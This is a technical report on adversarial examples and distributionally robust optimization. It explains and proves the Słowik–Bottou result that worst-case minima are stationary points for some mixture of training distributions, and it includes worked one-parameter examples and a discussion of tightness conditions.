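# Can the data distribution alone explain adversarial vulnerability? Stationarity results for worst-case training

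## Adversarial examples, expected risk and worst-case training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set of allowed changes, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. In a machine learning lecture, Sharan (2025) shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 90% confidence. With a small amount of adversarial noise added, the classifier labels it "airplane" with 99.9% confidence, though people still see a pig. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2014, and it has persisted despite many attempts to fix it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still consider it unsolved after a decade of work.

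Adversarial vulnerability may come from the training data, since ordinary collections of photographs contain no maliciously altered images. If so, a better collection might fix it. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that, roughly, each solution of robust training has a corresponding distribution of examples on which the ordinary training loss has zero gradient at that solution. This appears to support the idea that better data would help, but how strongly depends on the exact meaning of several terms.

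### How small is a small change?

A digital image is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. Researchers usually keep δ small by bounding its norm. The max norm of δ is the largest change it makes to any single number, and an attacker with budget κ may use any δ whose max norm is at most κ. The set of perturbations the attacker may use is called the perturbation class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with κ = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

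Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for logistic regression, a very simple classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a digit based on whether the total is above or below a threshold. To reduce the total, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by κ and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by κ. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the total falls by κmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than κ. At κ = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read the digits.

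Deep networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, so attackers search for it, typically by using the gradient of the model's error to change the image in ways that increase the error while staying within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they report accuracy under the strongest attacks they have run, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy at κ = 8/255.

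### Expected risk and ordinary training

Write z for one example, usually a pair (x, y) of an image and its correct label, and w for the parameters of the model, which in a neural network are its weights. The loss ℓ(z, w) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters w does on z. If examples come from a distribution P, the expected risk is the average loss:

C_P(w) = E[ℓ(z, w)], with z drawn from P.

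Ordinary training runs gradient descent on the average loss over a fixed dataset, with no attacker altering the inputs. This average approximates C_P, which weights the loss on each input by how often P produces that input. Cameras almost never produce a picture of a pig overlaid with one particular pattern of noise, so a model can fail on every such picture with hardly any increase in its expected risk.

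A local minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the function. A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero. The function (w² − 1)² is stationary at w = −1, 0 and 1, but w = 0 is a local maximum, while the other two are local minima. With two parameters, a stationary point can also be a saddle, such as the origin for u² − v², which is a minimum along the u axis and a maximum along the v axis. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with w². For a differentiable convex function, every stationary point is a global minimum. The expected risk of a deep network is not convex in w, so a zero gradient does not by itself show that w is even a local minimum.

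### Training against the worst case

If the average ignores the attacker, the obvious repair is to put the attacker inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the central object of study. Their objective, known as min-max or adversarial training, is

min over w of E[ max over allowed δ of ℓ((x + δ, y), w) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

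The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, an attack runs for a few steps against the current network, the perturbed images replace the originals, and the network takes one ordinary gradient step on them.

Min-max training makes networks considerably more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With min-max training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Later models do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four strong adversarially trained models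 on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best model had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks at κ = 4/255, so it still misclassified more than a third of the attacked images, even with this smaller budget.

A robust local minimum is a choice of parameters at which no small change lowers the worst-case risk. It does not necessarily give a good classifier. When Mądry and colleagues used a strong attack to train networks that were too small, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, which made them immune to perturbations but useless as classifiers.

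Each step of min-max training is ordinary training on an altered dataset. The full procedure differs from ordinary training because the alteration keeps changing, since the worst noise for the current weights is not the worst noise for the next ones. Goodfellow and colleagues described their early version as one in which they "continually update our supply of adversarial examples". A natural question is whether a single fixed dataset could do the same job.

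### One problem over many distributions

That thought becomes precise in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which replaces the single distribution P with a whole family Q and minimizes the largest expected risk in the family:

min over w of max over P in Q of C_P(w).

The family Q can be small. In an example from Słowik and Bottou, a majority and a minority need different classification boundaries. A linear classifier trained on everyone was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. With Q consisting of the two groups, DRO was right on 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority.

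For adversarial examples, let φ be a map that sends every example z to an allowed alteration φ(z), which may change the image within the budget but not the label. If z follows P, then φ(z) follows a new distribution, P_φ. When Q is the set of all P_φ, DRO becomes a search for parameters that do well under the most damaging map.

This is the same problem as min-max training, where the attacker chooses a perturbation for each image separately, because a map can also treat each image separately. Suppose a dataset has two images with two allowed versions each, and that for the current w the losses are 1 and 3 on the versions of the first image and 2 and 5 on the versions of the second. Min-max training averages the worst losses, which gives (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The four possible maps have average losses of 1.5, 3, 2.5 and 4, and the largest is also 4.

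With infinitely many possible images, this step needs more care, because choices made image by image might not form a map that one can average over. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, showed that the two quantities agree if the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input. This means that the loss never jumps upward as one moves an arbitrarily small distance away from a point, though it may jump downward. Every continuous loss has this property. They also showed that, under the same condition, the attacker gains nothing from randomness. Enlarging Q to the infinity-Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution obtainable by moving each example at most a distance κ, possibly at random, does not change the worst-case risk.

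DRO also covers other kinds of adversary. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) study an adversary that may choose any distribution but is penalized more the further that distribution is from the training data. Min-max training is the case of DRO with a hard limit on how far each example may move.

### The right examples to start with

Once min-max training is written as a DRO problem, the theorem of Słowik and Bottou applies to it. Under regularity conditions, every robust local minimum is a stationary point of the expected risk for some fixed distribution of examples, so the gradient of ordinary training on that distribution is zero at that minimum. For infinite families of distributions, their proof requires a condition called tightness, which holds for images because pixel values are bounded.

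Słowik and Bottou ask whether this means adversarial examples would be no issue if we had "the right examples to start with". They had already raised the question in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), where they also asked whether the right data augmentation scheme, which adds altered copies of the training examples, would be enough. Their answer is cautious because the distribution in the theorem depends on every detail of the DRO problem, especially which perturbations are allowed. They conclude that no single "unbiased" dataset would remove the difficulty.

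The question runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The stationarity claim: for a given robust solution, some distribution of examples makes that solution a stationary point of the expected risk.
2. The training claim: there is a distribution on which ordinary training produces a robust model.
3. The diagnosis claim: today's models are vulnerable because their training distribution is the wrong one.

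Under its conditions, the theorem establishes the stationarity claim for robust local minima, but the training claim does not follow. For example, the function (w² − 1)² has zero gradient at w = 0, yet gradient descent from any other nearby point moves away towards −1 or 1. A robust network could be at the same kind of stationary point of the expected risk. Even if it were at a minimum, training might reach other, non-robust minima first. The theorem also covers bad robust local minima, so it would apply to a network that predicts the same class for every input if that network were one.

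Słowik and Bottou go beyond their theorem when they write that, apart from effects of nonconvexity, DRO is practically equivalent to training on a well-chosen distribution. They believe these effects disappear in overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit all their training examples exactly, but they say this conjecture needs more evidence.

The choice of distribution for the perturbed images also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits to which they had added random noise, moving each pixel up or down by κ = 0.25. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples made with a simple one-step attack, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained against the attack itself. The perturbation budget was the same in each case. Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack because its effects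 on the model's output mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes all push the output in the same direction. This result shows that success would depend mostly on which distribution is chosen within the perturbation class, though one failed candidate does not refute the training claim.

The diagnosis claim is stronger still, because it is about causes. A dataset that made ordinary training produce robust networks would be a remedy, but it would not necessarily show what caused the vulnerability. Such a dataset might be highly artificial, perhaps built with the help of an already robust network, so its existence would not show that ordinary photographs misrepresent pigs.

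Some evidence suggests that the cause lies outside any individual network. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on others, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) takes this as a sign that they exploit either the data distribution or the learning process. We cannot use transfer between models to distinguish the two, since models that share their data usually share much of their training method as well. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the models. They argue that networks that behave almost linearly are easy to train, but that near-linearity lets many small input changes add up. They also point out that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but that standard supervised training does not require it to find one.

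The gains from min-max training also don't establish whether the data distribution alone explains adversarial vulnerability. Mądry and colleagues trained a far more robust network on the standard CIFAR-10 photographs by changing the objective, which seems to count against blaming the data, but the maps φ let us describe the same change as training on different data, with new data chosen at every step.

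## A worst-case minimum over finitely many distributions is stationary for a mixture

The stationarity claim is easiest to prove when the family Q is a finite list of distributions P₁, …, P_K. These might be K groups of people, or K versions of one image collection, each altered in its own fixed way. C_k(w) denotes the expected risk under P_k. A mixture of these distributions has nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ_K that sum to one. Sampling from the mixture means choosing one of the distributions, P_k with probability λ_k, and then drawing an example from it. In practice, this means pooling K datasets so that a share λ_k of the examples comes from the k-th.

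Słowik and Bottou prove in Theorem 1 that if w* is a local minimum of the largest of the risks C₁(w), …, C_K(w), and every C_k is differentiable, then some mixture P_mix of P₁, …, P_K satisfies ∇C_{P_mix}(w*) = 0. The theorem doesn't assume convexity, so it covers deep networks whose risks are differentiable. Their 2021 version requires differentiability only at w*.

### Why some mixture has zero gradient

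Let g_k be the gradient of C_k at w*. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the K risks, so its gradient at w* is λ₁g₁ + … + λ_Kg_K. As the weights vary, these averages fill the convex hull of the gradients, which is a line segment for two gradients and usually a triangle for three. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that this hull contains the origin. The proof is by contradiction.

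1. Call the hull A. It is closed, so it has a point u closest to the origin, and u is not zero because A misses the origin.
2. Take any other point x in A. The segment from u to x lies inside A, so no point on it is closer to the origin than u. The squared distance from the origin to u + t(x − u) is ‖u‖² + 2t⟨u, x − u⟩ + t²‖x − u‖². If ⟨u, x − u⟩ were negative, this would drop below ‖u‖² for small t. Hence ⟨u, x⟩ ≥ ‖u‖² for every x in A. Write c for the positive number ‖u‖².
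3. Each g_k belongs to A, so ⟨u, g_k⟩ ≥ c. Now move the parameters from w* to w* − tu. Each risk C_k falls by at least tc, up to an error that shrinks faster than t. With only K risks to consider, one small t lowers them all.
4. If all the risks fall, the largest falls too. This happens arbitrarily close to w*, which contradicts the assumption that w* is a local minimum.

Steps 1 and 2 prove the separation lemma, by which any closed convex set that does not contain the origin can be strictly separated from it by a hyperplane. The rest of the argument uses the fact that no small step from a worst-case minimum can lower every risk at once. Some weighted average of the gradients must therefore be zero, and the λ_k are its weights.

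The proof uses only slopes, so it gives a stationary point, not necessarily a minimum. It also needs K to be finite so that A is closed and a single step size t suffices. Infinite families therefore need extra conditions such as tightness.

### Only the worst distributions need weight

The published proof uses the gradients of all K distributions, including those whose risk at w* is well below the maximum. This can make the conclusion trivial. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.5 on one of the distributions whatever its parameters are. The gradient of that risk is zero everywhere, so putting all the weight on that distribution satisfies the theorem's conclusion at every w, whether or not w is a worst-case minimum.

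We can fix this by defining A as the convex hull of the gradients of only those risks that attain the maximum at w*. If A doesn't contain the origin, the lemma again gives a direction that lowers all of these risks. The other risks may rise in that direction, but they start strictly below the maximum, and by continuity they stay below it for a short enough step. The maximum therefore falls, which gives the same contradiction as before. So A contains the origin, and there are always suitable weights that are zero on every distribution that doesn't attain the maximum.

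This sharper form is standard in minimax optimization. *A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions* (Dolgopolik, 2020) builds on a formula for how fast a maximum of smooth functions changes in a direction h. The rate is the largest slope in direction h among the functions that attain the maximum. At an unconstrained local minimum, this rate can't be negative in any direction, or equivalently, the convex hull of those functions' gradients contains the origin.

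In the sharper form, the mixture puts weight only on distributions that attain the maximum at w*. If only one does, its own gradient must be zero at w*, and no mixing is necessary. If several do, the mixture's risk at w* equals the worst-case risk, since it is an average of equal numbers. In the adversarial setting, the weight falls only on alterations of the dataset that give the model at w* its highest risk, so the dataset that the result guarantees depends on that particular model.

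### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter w that predicts y as wx, with squared loss. Let P₁ always produce the example x = 1, y = 1, and let P₂ always produce x = 2, y = −2. The two risks are

C₁(w) = (w − 1)² and C₂(w) = 4(w + 1)².

The best parameter is 1 for P₁ and −1 for P₂. Between these values C₁ falls as w grows while C₂ rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 1 − w = 2(w + 1) gives w = −1/3, where both risks equal 16/9, or about 1.78.

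At this point the slope of C₁ is −8/3 and the slope of C₂ is 16/3. They cancel when λ₁ is twice λ₂, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The corresponding dataset has two copies of the first example for each copy of the second, and its average loss is

(2/3)(w − 1)² + (4/3)(w + 1)².

The derivative is 4w + 4/3, which is zero only at w = −1/3. Since this function is convex, ordinary training on the 2:1 dataset returns the worst-case solution. Both the stationarity claim and the training claim hold in this example.

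The proportions have to be right, though. A balanced dataset with one copy of each example gives w = −0.6, where C₁ is 2.56 and C₂ is 0.64, so the worst-case risk is 2.56, well above 1.78. P₁ needs the larger weight because its risk is less steep than P₂'s near the solution, so it takes more copies of P₁'s example to cancel the gradient from P₂.

We can also find the same weights by looking for the mixture that is hardest to fit. If a share λ of the data comes from P₁, the lowest average loss that any w can achieve is 16λ(1 − λ)/(4 − 3λ), which is largest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 16/9. This method works for convex losses in general, so finding the weights is itself an optimization problem.

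### Calibration constants

Comparing raw risks can be unfair when some distributions are harder than others. Suppose the labels in P₂ are noisy, so that y is −1 or −3 with equal probability instead of always −2. This adds 1 to C₂ at every w. The worst-case solution still moves from −0.333 to about −0.465, which raises the risk on P₁ to offset noise that the model can't predict.

Słowik and Bottou allow for this with calibration constants. A calibration constant r_k is a number subtracted from the risk of P_k before taking the maximum, so that the problem becomes

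min over w of max over k of (C_k(w) − r_k).

With r₂ = 1, the noise in the example cancels and the solution returns to −1/3. Theorem 1 and its proof carry over unchanged, because subtracting a constant does not change a gradient. The constants affect only where w* is and which distributions attain the maximum there.

The constants still matter a good deal. For the earlier noiseless risks, setting r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1 makes the two terms cross where 3w² + 10w + 2 = 0, which gives w ≈ −0.214. The slopes there are about −2.43 and 6.29, so the weight on P₁ rises from 0.67 to 0.72. The table shows the solution for a range of constants.

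| r₂ (with r₁ = 0) | Solution w | Weight on P₁ | Weight on P₂ | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.778 | 1.778 |
| 1 | −0.214 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 1.473 | 2.473 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.657 | 5.657 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

As r₂ goes from −4 to 16, the solution passes through every mixture of the two distributions. This problem therefore has no single right dataset until someone decides how much extra risk on P₂ is tolerable. Słowik and Bottou likewise describe choosing the constants as stating which outcomes are acceptable.

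One of several ways to choose the r_k is to set each to the lowest risk that the model can reach on P_k alone. The worst case then measures how much sharing a model with the other distributions raises the risk on each one. This method would have given r₂ = 1 in the noisy example, but it requires training a separate model for every distribution.

Another recipe, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), compensates for small samples by adding C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuning constant. In the notation above, this makes r_k negative, with the largest magnitude for the smallest groups. The paper's Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its rarest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The adjustment raised accuracy on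 the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Earlier results, and what the theorem added

The direct precursor is Proposition 2 of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers data collected in several environments, such as different places or times. It subtracts a baseline from each environment's risk and minimizes the largest result. These baselines are calibration constants. According to the proposition, under certain conditions the minimizer is a first-order stationary point of a weighted sum of the environments' risks.

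Their proof replaces the maximum with an extra variable M and minimizes M subject to C_k(w) − r_k ≤ M for every k. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are standard in constrained optimization, then give each constraint a nonnegative multiplier λ_k such that the gradient of M + Σ λ_k(C_k(w) − r_k − M) is zero at the solution. The gradient with respect to w is Σ λ_k g_k, so this weighted sum is zero. The derivative with respect to M is 1 − Σ λ_k, so the multipliers sum to one.

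KKT theory guarantees multipliers only under a constraint qualification, a condition that rules out degenerate constraints. For example, if we minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only allowed point is x = 0, where the constraint has zero slope, so no multiple of that slope can cancel the slope of x. Arjovsky and colleagues assume a constraint qualification, but Słowik and Bottou don't need one because they argue directly from the separation lemma. The worst-case problem can't be degenerate in this way, because raising M loosens every constraint at once.

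Arjovsky and colleagues used the proposition as an argument against robust training. In their example, a variable X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ in environments with noise variances of 10 and 20. The best linear predictor puts a weight of about 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and about 0.95 in the second. Any mixture of the two also leads to a large weight on X₂, as does the worst-case solution. The predictor fails badly in a new environment where something else sets X₂, for instance to a million. Reweighting the original distributions can't add information that none of them contains. Similarly, a mixture built from one class of adversarial perturbations gives no guarantee against changes outside that class.

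Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues has a stronger conclusion but needs stronger assumptions. The loss must be continuous and convex in the parameters. The set of allowed parameters and the family of distributions must both be convex and compact, where a convex family is one that contains all its mixtures. Under these assumptions, any worst-case minimizer w* also minimizes the expected risk under some distribution Q* in the family.

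The proof shows that w* and Q* form a saddle point, meaning that no distribution in the family has a higher risk than Q* at w*, and no parameters have a lower risk than w* under Q*. The second condition is the proposition. In the worked example, with w restricted to a bounded interval, the saddle point is w = −1/3 and the 2:1 mixture. Every mixture has risk 16/9 at that w, and 16/9 is the lowest risk that any w achieves on the 2:1 mixture.

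Even where such a distribution exists, finding it may be no easier than robust training. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the weights depend on w*, so finding them requires solving a version of the DRO problem. A common shortcut, sampling every group equally often, can miss the right weights. The team compared networks trained this way with networks trained by DRO. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with DRO. These networks are not convex, so the comparison doesn't settle whether better weights would have closed the gap, but it does show that balanced data is not automatically the right data, as in the example with one parameter.

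Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, avoid the need for convexity in the parameters by optimizing over functions instead. The usual losses are convex in a model's output even when they are not convex in its parameters. For a finite list of distributions and a bounded loss of this kind, they prove that the hardest mixture has a minimizer that solves the DRO problem. The hardest mixture is the one with the highest Bayes error, which is the lowest average loss that any function could achieve on it. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, they also show that finding the mixture weights is a concave maximization problem, so any local maximum is global. The result assumes that the model can represent every relevant function and that training finds the best one. Neither is guaranteed for a real network, especially one facing an attacker.

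Theorem 1 assumes less than either of these minimax results but guarantees only a zero gradient. Słowik and Bottou removed the constraint qualification and added a converse, which shows that a minimum of a mixture's risk is also a worst-case minimum for suitable calibration constants. They also extended the theorem from finite lists of distributions to the infinite families that adversarial perturbations require.

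## Infinitely many perturbations and why a bounded domain matters

The proof of Theorem 1 requires a finite list of distributions, but an attacker who alters images can choose from infinitely many. If pixels can take any real value between 0 and 1, even one pixel has uncountably many allowed changes, and every map φ from images to altered images produces a distribution P_φ.

The finite proof breaks in two places. The first is where it takes one small step that lowers every risk. Each risk falls by at least c times the step size, minus an error that shrinks faster than the step. With infinitely many risks, these errors may have no common bound, so there may be no step small enough to lower them all. For example, suppose the loss is w + zw², where z can be any nonnegative number. At w = 0, the loss has slope 1 for every z, so no mixture has a slope near zero. Yet w = 0 minimizes the worst-case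 loss, because at any other w the loss grows without limit as z grows.

The proof also requires the convex hull of the gradients to be closed, so that the hull has a point nearest the origin. The convex hull of an infinite closed set may not be closed. For example, the points on or above the curve y = 1/(1 + x²) form a closed set, but their convex hull is everything strictly above the horizontal axis. This hull comes arbitrarily close to the origin without containing it, so if the gradients filled such a set, some mixtures would have tiny gradients but none would have a gradient of zero.

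Słowik and Bottou therefore apply the separation lemma to the closure of the hull, which includes its limit points. For each ε > 0 this gives a mixture whose gradient at w* has length at most ε, provided the errors have a common bound. This is much weaker than Theorem 1, because the mixtures may not converge to any distribution as ε shrinks. Their example is a family containing every normal distribution on the real line with variance 1. An equal mixture of t² of these, with means evenly spaced between −t and t, spreads more thinly over a longer interval as t grows. A limit would have to be a uniform distribution on the whole line, which doesn't exist, so neither the sequence of mixtures nor any subsequence converges.

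### The theorem for infinite families

Tightness rules out this kind of escape. A family Q is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a single closed and bounded set K such that P(K) ≥ 1 − ε for every P in Q. The normal distributions above are not tight, since for any bounded interval some of them have nearly all their mass outside it.

The theorem also uses weak convergence. Distributions P₁, P₂, … converge weakly to P if the average of f under P_j tends to its average under P for every bounded continuous function f. A point mass is a distribution that always produces the same example. Point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 0. Point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on do not converge weakly to any distribution.

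Theorem 2 of Słowik and Bottou has these hypotheses:

- Q is a tight family of distributions on Rⁿ, and w* is a local minimum of the worst-case risk over Q, with or without calibration constants.
- Q_mix is the set of all mixtures of distributions in Q, together with their weak limits.
- There is a function h(z, w), bounded and continuous for w in some neighbourhood of w*, such that ∇C_P(w) = E[h(z, w)] for every P in Q_mix.
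- There is a constant M such that ‖h(z, w) − h(z, w′)‖ ≤ M‖w − w′‖ for almost every z. In other words, h is Lipschitz in w, with the same constant for all examples.

Under the theorem's assumptions, Q_mix contains a distribution P_mix with ∇C_{P_mix}(w*) = 0. The function h is usually the gradient of the loss on one example, but the theorem only requires that its average under a distribution P equal ∇C_P.

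The proof starts like the finite one and then needs a limit.

1. Let Ā be the closure of the convex hull of the gradients g_P = ∇C_P(w*) for P in Q. If Ā misses the origin, the separation lemma gives a direction u, which we can scale to length one, and a number c > 0 such that ⟨u, g_P⟩ ≥ c for every P in Q.
2. Move from w* to w* − tu. By the Lipschitz condition the gradient of each risk changes by at most Mt along the way, so every risk falls by at least tc − Mt²/2. For t up to c/M this is at least tc/2. The worst-case risk then falls by at least tc/2 as well, which contradicts the choice of w*. So Ā contains the origin.
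3. For each n there is therefore a finite mixture P_n of distributions in Q whose gradient at w* is shorter than 1/n. If every distribution in Q has at least 1 − ε of its mass in K, so does every mixture of them, and hence the sequence P₁, P₂, … is tight.
4. Prokhorov's theorem states that every tight sequence of distributions on Rⁿ has a subsequence that converges weakly to a distribution. Call this limit P_mix. It belongs to Q_mix by definition.
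5. Since h(z, w*) is bounded and continuous in z, its average under P_n tends, along the subsequence, to its average under P_mix. The averages under P_n tend to zero, so the average under P_mix is zero.

Step 2 plays the role of the finite proof, with M as the common bound on the errors. The last two steps turn "almost zero" into "zero". Step 4 needs tightness, and step 5 needs h to be bounded, which is easy to overlook. To see why this matters, let P_i produce z = 0 with probability 1 − 1/i and z = i with probability 1/i, for i = 1, 2, 3, …. This family is tight, since no member has more than 1/R of its mass beyond R. Let the loss be w² + w·s(z), where s(z) is 1 for z up to 1 and 2 − z beyond that. The risk under P_i is w² + w/i, so the worst-case minimum is at w = 0, where the gradients are 1/i. These gradients tend to zero, but the P_i converge to the point mass at 0, where the gradient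 is 1. Every distribution in Q_mix therefore has a positive gradient at w = 0. However large i is, the rare example at z = i has a negative gradient large enough to affect the average, but the limit distribution doesn't contain that example.

### Why images satisfy the tightness condition

Pixel values in a digital image are bounded. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) requires the attacker's altered image to lie inside the box [0, 1]ⁿ as well as within the budget, since otherwise it isn't a valid image. The box is closed and bounded, so we can take K to be the whole box, and every distribution of images has all its mass there. The labels add only a finite set of possibilities, so the family of all distributions of labelled images is tight, whatever the attacker does.

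This works only on a bounded domain. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) shows that the family of all distributions on a closed domain is tight exactly when the domain is bounded. If the domain is unbounded, every bounded set K leaves out some point, and the point mass at that point assigns no probability to K.

Smaller families of distributions can be tight even on an unbounded domain, and the family produced by adversarial perturbations is an example. Any single distribution on Rⁿ has at least 1 − ε of its mass in some bounded set. If the attacker can move each example by at most κ, that mass stays within κ of the set, so enlarging the set by κ gives a bounded set that contains at least 1 − ε of the mass of every P_φ. For instance, a standard normal distribution has 99% of its mass between −2.58 and 2.58. If each example moves by at most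 0.1, every resulting distribution has at least 99% between −2.68 and 2.68. Kuhn and colleagues prove tightness for the whole infinity-Wasserstein ball, which also allows random moves. They also show that the ball contains its weak limits, so here P_mix is within the attacker's budget.

The argument depends on limiting how far examples move. If an adversary can replace 1% of the examples with anything, the resulting family of distributions is not tight on an unbounded domain, because that 1% can be arbitrarily far away. Kuhn and colleagues prove a general version of this for families defined by certain measures of how much two distributions differ. They also show that limiting the average distance moved, or the average squared distance, ensures tightness if the original distribution has a finite moment of the same order.

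Słowik and Bottou call tightness "doubly obvious" for adversarial examples, since both the images and the perturbations are bounded. Bounded perturbations alone, however, don't guarantee the bounded gradient that Theorem 2 also requires. For example, in linear regression with normally distributed inputs and squared loss (wx − y)², small perturbations of the data distribution form a tight family, but the gradient 2(wx − y)x is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. A closed and bounded domain guarantees both tightness and a bounded gradient, provided the gradient is continuous in z, because any continuous function is bounded on such a domain.

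### What goes wrong on an unbounded line

A model with one parameter shows that the theorem really needs tightness. Let the loss be

ℓ(z, w) = w/(1 + z²) + w²,

and let the adversary choose any point z on the real line, so that Q contains every point mass. The derivative in w is 1/(1 + z²) + 2w. It is continuous, it is bounded for w near any fixed value, and it is Lipschitz in w with M = 2. Only tightness fails.

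For positive w, the adversary maximizes the loss at z = 0, where it equals w + w². For negative w, the first term of the loss is negative, and the adversary brings it closer to zero by moving z further out. The loss approaches w² without reaching it, and the worst case is this supremum. The worst-case risk is therefore w + w² for positive w and w² for negative w, and its minimum is at w = 0.

At w = 0 the derivative is 1/(1 + z²), which is positive for every z. Its average is therefore positive under every distribution on the line, finitely supported or not, so the worst-case solution is not stationary for any dataset.

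Now restrict z to [−3, 3]. For negative w, the adversary's best choices are z = 3 and z = −3, which give a risk of w/10 + w². This is smallest at w = −0.05, where it equals −0.0025. For positive w the worst-case risk is positive, so w = −0.05 is the worst-case solution. At this w, the derivative of the risk at z = 3 is 1/10 + 2(−0.05) = 0, so the point mass at z = 3 is a P_mix. Because the risk is convex in w, ordinary training on that single example returns the worst-case solution.

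With bounds of −R and R, the solution is −1/(2(1 + R²)) and the point mass is at z = R. At R = 10, the solution is about −0.005. As R grows, the solution approaches 0 and the training example that produces it goes to infinity.

In this example the failure is mild. Ordinary training on the point mass at z = 10 gives w ≈ −0.005, whose worst-case risk on the whole line is only about 0.000025 above the minimum. Training on more distant points brings the worst-case risk arbitrarily close to the minimum, but without tightness no single distribution reaches it exactly.

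The example also shows why the theorem includes weak limits. If z may take any value strictly between −3 and 3, the family is still tight and the worst-case solution is still w = −0.05. But the derivative at this w is positive for every allowed z, and therefore for every mixture of allowed points. It is zero only at z = 3 and z = −3, where the point masses are weak limits of allowed point masses.

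### Which models satisfy the hypotheses?

Logistic regression on the unit cube satisfies all of these conditions. With labels y of −1 or 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) and its gradient in w is −yx/(1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩)). The gradient is continuous and never longer than x, so for d pixels its length is at most √d, and its Lipschitz constant is at most d/4. For handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels, these bounds are 28 and 196. The loss is convex in w, so any robust minimum also minimizes the expected risk under P_mix. The training claim from the start of the report therefore holds in the sense that ordinary training on P_mix has that minimum as a solution.

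The theorem requires the worst-case risk to have a minimum. If some w classifies every allowed version of every training image correctly by a positive margin, then doubling w lowers the loss on all of them, as does each further doubling, so the risk has no minimum. The same happens in a neural network whose last layer can grow without limit. For logistic regression, adding a penalty μ‖w‖² to the loss guarantees a minimum. The penalty adds only 2μw to the gradient, which is harmless in a bounded neighbourhood of w*.

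A neural network also qualifies if its activation functions, the nonlinear functions between its layers, are smooth, as tanh and the logistic function are. If the loss is smooth too, the gradient and the second derivatives in w are continuous in both z and w. They therefore have finite maxima over a closed and bounded set of images and a small closed ball of parameters around w*, and these maxima give the bound on h and the constant M. For a deep network, M may be enormous, and it may grow without limit as the weights do. P_mix still exists, because the theorem needs only a finite M near w*, but the proof then gives little idea of how large a neighbourhood it covers.

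For text, the domain is often finite. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens. Any family of distributions on a finite set is tight, and every function on the set is continuous and bounded. There are only finitely many maps φ from sequences to altered sequences, so the family of all P_φ is finite and Theorem 1, which requires only that the risks be differentiable, is enough. This holds whether an attacker swaps letters, words or whole sentences.

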